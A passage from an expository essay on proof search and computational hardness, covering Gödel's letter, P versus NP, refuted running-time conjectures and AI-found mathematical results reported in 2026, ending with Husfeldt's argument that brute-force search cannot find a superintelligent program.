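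The checker points out faulty steps and can check each lemma, or intermediate result, separately. If it could only accept or reject whole texts, this would be a black-box problem. If a proof consists of ten one-page lemmas and the solver knows which ten to prove, the times needed to find them add up instead of multiplying, as with the letters of Dawkins's phrase. Choosing the lemmas is the hard part, because the checker can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will help prove the theorem.

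### Gödel's letter

In *The Gödel Letter* (1956), the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how fast a machine could search for proofs. He imagined a machine that takes any statement F and number n, and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs for the F that takes the most steps. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

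If φ(n) grew only like k·n or k·n² for some constant k, he wrote, a machine could completely replace the mental work of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions. They would only need to choose an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. Such a machine would cut the number of steps from N, the number of candidate texts, to about log N or (log N)². For a one-page proof of 3,000 symbols, n² is nine million.

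Gödel thought it "completely within the realm of possibility" that φ(n) grows this slowly. He pointed to other problems with similarly large savings over exhaustive search, and wondered how much the search could be shortened when testing whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena answered that question with a polynomial-time test.

Gödel's main question is close to P versus NP, which computer scientists first stated in its modern form 15 years later. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, so the search for a proof of length n is in NP. Programmers can also rewrite guest-list puzzles as searches of this kind. So φ(n), the number of steps the search needs, stays below some fixed power of n if and only if P = NP. Gödel hoped for a power no higher than two.

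Gödel also stated without proof that φ(n) is at least k·n for some constant k, and Buss (1995) proved it in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. This lower bound is weak, because writing down a proof of length n already takes n steps. Nobody has shown that the search must take more than a polynomial number of steps, so theorists have proved very little about how much better than brute force a solver could be.

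### True statements that have no proof

Some searches for a proof can never succeed. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel proved that if the standard systems of axioms are free of contradictions, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted within them.

A later theorem gives a short way to see why. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program X, whether X eventually stops. Take any system of axioms that proves only true statements, and suppose that whenever a program never stops, the system can prove it. A computer could then settle the question for every X by alternating between running X one step further and checking the next possible proof that X never stops. Eventually, either X would stop or a proof would turn up. No program can do this, so there must be a program that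 never stops even though the system cannot prove it.

The same reasoning shows that some short statements have only extremely long proofs. If X stops, the record of its run proves it. Suppose a computable formula gave the maximum length of the shortest proof for any provable statement of a given size. A computer could search all texts up to that length and, if it found no proof that X stops, conclude that X runs forever. This would again contradict Turing's theorem, so no computable formula gives such a maximum, however fast it grows.

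These limits apply to every solver, including a superintelligence, but only within a given system. Mathematicians can add an axiom that settles an undecided statement, although the larger system will leave other statements undecided. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Some unprovable truths therefore have the simple form "this equation has no whole-number solution". One of the AI-written proofs of October 2026 extends Matiyasevich's result to solutions in fractions, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math*.

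A mathematician who has failed to prove a statement usually can't tell whether it is false, unprovable or just hard to prove. Until 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could have been any of the three.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't squash nearby points together, so it can be reversed within a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output.

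In one dimension this is easy to prove, because the determinant is just the slope, and a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. In higher dimensions, mathematicians had published several proofs that turned out to be wrong. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the inputs, the three outputs are:

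1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 at every point, so the map doubles all volumes and, because of the minus sign, turns shapes into their mirror images. A computer can quickly confirm the determinant by multiplying out its formula, in which everything except the −2 cancels. The conjecture therefore implies that different inputs always give different outputs, but the table shows three inputs that give the same output.

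| Input (x, y, z) | First output | Second output | Third output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

This counterexample refutes the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. Others had already published a Lean version on the day of the announcement.

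Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find this map. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with 120 coefficients. Its determinant could have terms up to degree 18, so for the determinant to be constant, the coefficients must satisfy about 1,300 equations. The coefficients in Alpöge's map are whole numbers between −3 and 12. A solver that allowed every whole number from −12 to 12 would have 25<sup>360</sup>, or about 10<sup>503</sup>, candidates to try. Even if the solver knew that 16 non-zero coefficients were enough, it would have about 3 × 10<sup>49</sup> candidates.

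Mathematicians have since found the structure behind the map, and Tao explains it with the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying the linear polynomial t − 1 by the quadratic (t − 2)(t − 3) gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3. Two other pairs of factors give the same cubic, because any of the three roots could belong to the linear factor. But if the cubic changes slightly, each root moves only slightly, so someone who knew the original factors can work out the new ones, as long as the linear factor's root differs from the other two. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

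A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients in total, two more than a map from three dimensions can use. Tao removes the extra two by imposing two conditions. The first fixes the scale of the factors and keeps the linear factor's root apart from the quadratic's roots. The second is a linear equation for the coefficients of their product, which is a cubic. Up to symmetry, there are only three kinds of such equation, and with one of them, polynomials in three freely chosen numbers describe all the remaining pairs of factors. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works.

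Someone who thought of multiplying polynomials would therefore have had three cases to examine instead of 10<sup>503</sup>. The explanation came after the map, so Fable may have found the map another way. Still, the explanation shows that the instance had a great deal of structure that specialists had overlooked for 87 years.

### Short proofs and very long ones

Another result that year also refuted an old conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For points in a square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for every positive δ, the number of pairs is below n<sup>1+δ</sup> for all large enough n.

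In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Blind search would have been useless, since points placed at random almost never lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Once the connection was known, people could use it too. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the model's result, and within days they and others had used related techniques on other important problems.

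A proof about Landau–Siegel zeros is an even clearer example. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run these endings are equally common. A similar rule holds for the remainders when primes are divided by any other number. A Landau–Siegel zero is a hypothetical solution of a certain equation. If one existed, then for some divisor the primes would largely avoid half of the available remainders over a very long stretch of numbers. Number theorists had tried for decades to prove that no such zeros exist.

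An OpenAI model proved it in October in eight pages, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Bill Banks of the University of Missouri wrote a detailed 19-page explanation. Bryce Kerr then shortened the proof to six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford to five. There are about 10<sup>22,000</sup> texts of five pages, and even Kontoyiannis's educated monkey would need to type some 10<sup>3,900</sup> of them. The model must have found its proof after going through at most a minute fraction of these texts.

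A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip one unit wide. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie within the strip. In a 199-page paper released in October, an OpenAI model proved that none lies more than three-eighths of a unit from the centre line. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who calls this a result that "no one ever imagined" proving without the full hypothesis.

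Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis by internal Anthropic models. For primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>, the October theorem limits the error in the predicted count to very roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly 10<sup>12</sup>.

Alpöge's announcement was four pages long (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026), but the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If a line averages 40 characters, there are about 10<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> texts of that length, and random typing would produce the complete works of Shakespeare far sooner than the proof. This length was manageable because Lean can check a proof piece by piece. Aaronson (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and restate them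 in a form they can understand.

### Four thousand problems and 372 results

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives the best evidence of how often such attempts succeed. It contained 722 papers, which the company grouped by problem. Leech and colleagues summarise the numbers:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those attempted |
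| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. (The 199-page paper on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing.)

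The three-hour figure covers only the successes. If the failures took equally long, OpenAI spent about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours per published result.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the model wrote between 1 and 20 million tokens, or word fragments, per result. Even 20 million tokens would be enough for only about 4,000 complete five-page candidate proofs in those three hours. That is far too few for brute force, so the model must have been very good at choosing what to try.

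Some of those ideas came from people. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a curved space with a related object from another field. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), also credits the papers with clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in many ways once they understood them. Reusing an old trick in an unexpected place is a way of exploiting structure, and people do it too. A model trained on most of the published literature has more tricks to choose from than any one person.

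A solver might find a counterexample to a general statement by generating candidates and testing each one until one fails, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. Only about one in five of the results in OpenAI's release was a counterexample. If nearly all the AI results had been counterexamples, they could have reflected fast testing more than good ideas.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found a similar share in a count that isn't limited to one company. The post ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that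 people had produced over the past decade. On this evidence, AI is no more dependent on counterexamples than human mathematicians are.

### How much the successes prove

Specialists worked on the Jacobian conjecture and the Landau–Siegel problem for decades before a solver with different abilities succeeded without a blind search. Before 2026, their lack of success could have been mistaken for a sign that human ingenuity had run out and only blind search remained. Long failure by people is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard for every solver. This also counts against the fourth step of the argument about superintelligence, since solvers that faced the same statements and the same rules of proof differed greatly in how well they did.

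The comparison is biased in favor of the AI models, though. A problem stays open because people have failed to solve it, so any list of open problems leaves out the many that people solved. A solver that was no better than people overall, but had different strengths, would still solve some of the problems on the list and look superhuman. This selection effect can't easily explain solving 32 of the top 100 problems in six months, but it means that such counts don't measure the average difference in ability.

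Attention matters as well. On 1 August 2026, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who pointed out that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since solved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. Mowshowitz concludes that the barrier is often just to ask a model the right question. Part of the apparent difficulty of these problems came from nobody having set a capable solver to work on them. (It also helps to know that a problem has a solution within reach, which the first solver didn't.)

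Published successes are a selected sample too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported a cost of less than $2,000 for each of the ten solutions but hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. According to the October release, about nine in ten attempts had produced no published result. Those failures are as hard to interpret as the human ones, because some of the remaining statements may be unprovable, some may have only enormously long proofs, and others may need one idea that the model didn't produce.

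### Does a missed proof suggest that P ≠ NP?

On 18 October, Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, wrote that short proofs like the one about Landau–Siegel zeros strongly suggest that P ≠ NP. 凤凰网 explains that an expert can check the five-page proof in a few hours, but the best mathematicians had searched for it for decades. If finding a proof were as easy as checking it, somebody should have found this one sooner.

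Gödel's letter shows that proof search is relevant to the conjecture, since a fast general method for it exists only if P = NP. But the conjecture is about how the running time of the best possible method grows as proofs get longer, and a single proof can't show that. A program that stores those five pages and prints them on request solves this instance immediately, whether or not P = NP.

We can also learn little about the best possible method from the decades of failure, because nobody was using that method. If P = NP and a fast method for finding proofs exists but hasn't been discovered, number theorists would still have relied on intuition and borrowed tricks, and could have missed the five-page proof just as easily. The failure is good evidence that people don't yet have a fast general method, but it is almost as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion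 about whether P = NP.

The October results don't show that P = NP either. If the average result took the model at most a few thousand times as many symbols as a five-page proof contains, that number resembles the k·n steps of Gödel's ideal machine, but it reflects only the successes. Gödel's machine would have to handle every statement and report when no proof of the given length exists. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on most of its problems, and those failures don't show that the problems have no short proofs. Some famous theorems could have easy proofs that people overlooked whether or not P = NP.

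Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Lichtman that what mathematicians call obvious is always relative, and that many open problems have turned out to be obvious to AI. Batson's view fits the evidence better, at least for the problems that the models solved. But according to Aaronson, as reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried their strongest internal models on P versus NP, so far without success.

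## Running-time limits, proved and refuted

As long as P versus NP is open, the claim that hard problems need something close to brute-force search depends on hardness conjectures. Computer scientists have made similar conjectures about much easier problems, and in October 2026 several turned out to be false.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

In the 3SUM problem, a solver gets a list of n whole numbers and must decide whether three of them add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 steps, but a method taught in introductory courses needs only about n². It first sorts the list, for example into −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 9. To check whether −7 belongs to a solution, it looks for two other numbers that add up to 7, starting with the smallest and the largest. The sum −3 + 9 = 6 is too small, so it replaces −3 with the next number up. Then 1 + 9 = 10 is too large, so it replaces 9 with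 the next number down. Then 1 + 5 = 6 is too small, so it replaces 1 with 2, and 2 + 5 = 7 is right. The method repeats this search for each number in the list. Every step brings the two positions closer together, so each of the at most n searches takes at most n steps.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two of n towns. If a direct road joins every two of 22 towns, about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> routes that visit no town twice connect any given pair. The standard method needs only 22³, or 10,648, steps for all the pairs together. It starts with the direct roads, then takes the towns one at a time and checks whether going through that town shortens the best route so far between any pair. That makes n² checks for each of n towns, or n³ in total.

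For decades, nobody improved on these methods by more than a factor that grows slower than any power of n. Theorists came to assume that no method could solve 3SUM in n<sup>1.99</sup> steps or shortest paths in n<sup>2.99</sup>, or in any other power below 2 and 3 respectively. Bill Gasarch explained why he believed this in notes he published about two years after writing them, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. His evidence was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. He had another reason to believe P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness of satisfiability, but to his regret he knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM or shortest paths.

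*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take about n<sup>1.9992</sup> and n<sup>2.9995</sup> steps. An internal Anthropic version of Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into a problem about sets. Given many small sets and a list of pairs of them, the task is to find which listed pairs have a member in common. The researchers had meant the translation as evidence that the set problem was hard, but it also turns any fast method for the set problem into a fast method for 3SUM and shortest paths. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) reveals all the overlaps at once, but most of the work goes into unlisted pairs. Claude adapted a matrix-multiplication algorithm from 1982 to skip the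 steps needed only for those pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

The improvement is very small. For a billion numbers, n<sup>2</sup> is 1.017 times n<sup>1.9992</sup>, so the new method takes about 1.6 per cent fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. Those factors could easily outweigh the gain. The method would halve the number of steps only for lists of more than 10<sup>376</sup> numbers.

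Lower bounds had also been proved for these problems, and they still hold. 3SUM needs about n² steps if the solver can learn about the numbers only by testing whether a combination of three of them is positive, negative or zero. Shortest paths need about n³ steps if the solver can only compare the lengths of routes. The new methods avoid these bounds because they convert the numbers into sets and multiply matrices. A program that sorts whole numbers into numbered slots avoids the lower bound for sorting by comparisons in the same way. A theorem about one type of solver can therefore look like a limit on all solvers until somebody finds another type.

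### The Fourier transform and multiplication

The Fourier transform takes n measurements, such as samples of a sound, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Doing this directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n operations, or about 20 million for a million samples. Programs also use it to multiply very long numbers. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about that many.

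OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained methods that run faster than n log n for both problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time for the transform as n(log n)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup>. Taken literally, that saves less than one step in 20 million for a million samples, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon.

In November OpenAI found the exact rate of growth for linear circuits, in which each operation multiplies two earlier results by constants and adds them. The transform takes about n√(log n) operations in this model, and OpenAI proved that no linear circuit can do better by more than a constant factor. The old figure of n log n, which had stood for 60 years, was therefore not a limit in this model. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5, so this is a larger improvement than October's,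 though it also ignores constant factors.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Only one of the conjectures that fell that October was about exponential search. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that solving a guest-list puzzle with n people and three people per condition takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that needs only

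2<sup>O(n log log n/√(log n))</sup>

steps, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a more elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent for a puzzle with 65,536 people would be 65,536, the same as for brute-force search. It would fall to half of n only when the puzzle had 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, people.

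The actual constants mean that any speedup appears only on far larger inputs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version and estimated that the improved algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods at about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables, a number with more than two billion digits. Using a simplified model of the running time, he also found that no algorithm of the same general design can gain anything below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause-learning solvers in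 practice.

The algorithm doesn't help with delivery routes. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best guaranteed method for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n stops, because rewriting the problem as a guest-list puzzle requires too many variables. Specifying each stop's position in the tour takes about log n yes-or-no choices, or n log n in total, and the extra variables more than cancel the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several problems whose solution must be a connected network.

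Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a more cautious hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It implies that no method solves every such puzzle in 2<sup>n<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps, or with any other power of n below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms are consistent with this. For delivery stops on a flat map, the refuted hypothesis implied that the exponent must grow at least as fast as √n, while the older one still implies that it must grow faster than n<sup>0.49</sup>. The new algorithms also don't refute the conjecture that no method reduces the exponent from n to a fixed fraction of n when conditions can name any number of people.

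### Determinants and permanents

In late November AI models proved a hardness conjecture that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the example of a table with rows 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6, then 7, 8, 9. There are six ways to choose one number from each row without using a column twice, and multiplying the numbers in each choice gives six products. The determinant adds three of these products and subtracts the other three, while the permanent adds all six.

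| Numbers chosen | Product | In the determinant | In the permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 5, 9 | 45 | +45 | +45 |
| 2, 6, 7 | 84 | +84 | +84 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 96 | +96 | +96 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 105 | −105 | +105 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 72 | −72 | +72 |
| 1, 6, 8 | 48 | −48 | +48 |
| Total | | 0 | 450 |

A table with 100 rows has about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> such products. A computer can still find its determinant in under a million steps, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. Gaussian elimination uses such subtractions to turn every number below the diagonal into zero, which leaves at most one nonzero product. The method works because of the minus signs in the determinant. In the example, subtracting four times the first row from the second and seven times the first row from the third leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent from 450 to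 72.

If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating the permanent of such a matrix is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, such as the valid guest lists for a puzzle.

Valiant also conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications produces the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the two classes in the conjecture's modern name. VP contains the formulas that a solver can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, reusing intermediate results as often as it likes. The determinant is one of them. VNP contains the formulas that come from adding up exponentially many values of a formula in VP. The permanent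 is a hardest member of VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that it is not in VP. (The exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.)

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean code, while OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines. Until then, the best lower bound for the permanent of an n × n table was only about n² log n.

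The new lower bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic's is 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)<sup>4/3</sup>, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. If both constants are 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then for a table with 1,024 rows Anthropic's bound is about 2<sup>22</sup> steps and OpenAI's about 2<sup>18</sup>, compared with about 2<sup>1,024</sup> for the best known method. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows. Nobody knows whether the number of steps required is closer to the lower bounds or to 2<sup>n</sup>.

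P ≠ NP doesn't follow, because the theorem restricts the solver to addition and multiplication and requires a formula that is right for all numbers. An ordinary computer can work on the individual digits of its input in any way, and it may need to handle only 0s and 1s. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) notes that a strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but the reverse implication isn't known. 3SUM has the same gap, since a solver outside the restricted model beat the lower bound for solvers inside it.

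### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that nothing in OpenAI's October release brought an answer closer. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He thinks a proof needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI models finding proofs within five years, so his forecast deserves only moderate weight. Varun Kanade of Oxford also says that new mathematical methods are needed, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

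Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, declines to guess when a proof might come. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. These small adjustments seem about right, since neither result is strong evidence about whether satisfiability has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Part of the difficulty is that theorists have proved that three broad kinds of argument can't work, or almost certainly can't:

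1. Relativization: an argument that would remain valid if every computer could consult the same black box fails, because some boxes make P equal to NP and Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) notes that others make them different.
2. Natural proofs: an argument that relies on an easily tested property that most functions have, but quickly computable ones lack, would also break standard kinds of cipher, so it fails if those ciphers are secure.
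3. Algebrization: an argument that avoids relativization only by replacing logical formulas with polynomials fails too, because it would remain valid for black boxes that evaluate such polynomials, and these can also make P and NP equal or different.

The proof that chess on large boards has no polynomial-time method relies on diagonalization, constructing a program that disagrees with each fast program on at least one input. Used alone, this technique can't settle P versus NP, because it works equally well when programs can consult any black box. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, and Aaronson thinks this lets them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. He can't yet say how they avoid the algebraic version of relativization.

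### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds to show that a proof of P ≠ NP would still leave open how hard typical instances are. Theorists have not yet ruled out any of them.

| World | What is true there | Typical instances of NP problems | Ciphers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Easy | Almost none are secure |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard instances are hard to find | Easy | Almost none are secure |
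| Pessiland | Some problems are typically hard, but there are no one-way functions | Some are hard | Almost none are secure |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key ciphers don't | Some are hard | Only those with a shared key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key ciphers exist | Some are hard | Both kinds |

P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, a superintelligence could solve nearly every instance that came up in practice, although worst-case searches would still take astronomically long. Pessiland is the worst world for everyone, because puzzles there can be hard to solve, but nobody can produce a hard puzzle together with its answer, as a cipher requires.

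Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania. Even there, only some problems have to be hard in typical cases, and making timetables and planning delivery routes need not be among them. Fortnow has argued since 2022 that technology is approaching what he calls Optiland, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP but ciphers still work. In Computational Complexity, he asks what P = NP would now make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods don't. One answer is proving that large random formulas near the threshold have no solution, though hardly anyone needs such proofs.

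### Which limits are theorems

The table sorts the main bounds by their status in December 2026.

| Bound | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Sorting 52 cards by comparing them takes at least 226 comparisons in the worst case | Theorem |
| Black-box search takes about N/2 tries, or about √N steps on a quantum computer | Theorem |
| Chess on boards of any size has no polynomial-time method | Theorem |
| Linear circuits for the Fourier transform need about n√(log n) operations | Theorem |
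| The permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | Theorem |
| P ≠ NP | Conjecture |
| Guest-list puzzles need more than 2<sup>n<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps | Conjecture |
| One-way functions exist | Conjecture |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps, and shortest paths need about n³ | Refuted |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers needs about n log n steps | Refuted |
| Guest-list puzzles need 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some constant c above zero | Refuted |

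The theorems concern restricted methods, black boxes or problems of unlimited size. None of them shows that an actual timetable, route or cipher is hard, so the argument's second step depends on the conjectures.

The refutations weaken the evidence for the remaining conjectures, because decades of failed attempts at refutation were also the main evidence for the refuted ones. But OpenAI's October release also included a proof of one hardness conjecture, the unique games conjecture, which states that finding even very rough approximate answers to certain systems of equations is NP-hard. P ≠ NP also has better support than the 3SUM conjecture had, since refuting it would speed up thousands of problems at once.

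Refuting a conjecture about running time has never made an exponential search fast. 3SUM, shortest paths and multiplication already had polynomial-time methods, and the new algorithm for guest-list puzzles is faster than older ones only for puzzles too large for any computer to store. For a puzzle with 1,000 people, the best earlier method with a guaranteed running time takes roughly 2<sup>386</sup> steps. A method that took n³ steps for n people would need only about 2<sup>30</sup>.

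## Searching for an intelligent program

A computer program is a text, so in principle a brute-force search could find a superintelligence by running every possible text as a program and testing how intelligently it behaves. In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) argues that such a search is hopeless and that nobody knows a better one. He was reviewing *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a machine far cleverer than people could wipe them out.

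Husfeldt imagines a library that contains every possible program text, most of it gibberish. He accepts functionalism, the view that a good enough simulation of a brain would itself be a mind. Some volume must therefore contain a program that simulates Einstein's brain and would respond as Einstein would have to any request, such as "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!" Other volumes must describe far better minds, since evolution is unlikely to have reached the best possible problem-solver in a few million generations.

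His example of a simple program is (print "Hello, world!"), which displays a greeting. It has 23 characters from an alphabet of 128, so there are 128<sup>23</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>48</sup>, texts of that length. A computer that had checked a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would still be checking the texts of 13 characters. A million such computers would get fewer than three characters further. Exhaustive search therefore can't find even this short program, and it won't find a superintelligent one.

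Husfeldt conceded that a better method exists, because evolution found the human brain through small improvements. A path of such improvements must therefore run through the library, but he thought nobody knew how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. AI researchers had largely given up symbolic reasoning for statistical methods such as machine learning, which he considered an unlikely path. He added that a generation of serious research had found nothing better than exhaustive search for many problems.

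He also admits that he may be wrong, since he is staking civilisation on the hardness of a problem he can't define. This is a serious weakness because hardness theorems apply only to precisely defined problems with instances of every size, and "build a superintelligence" is a single vague task that someone needs to solve only once.

### Structure in the library

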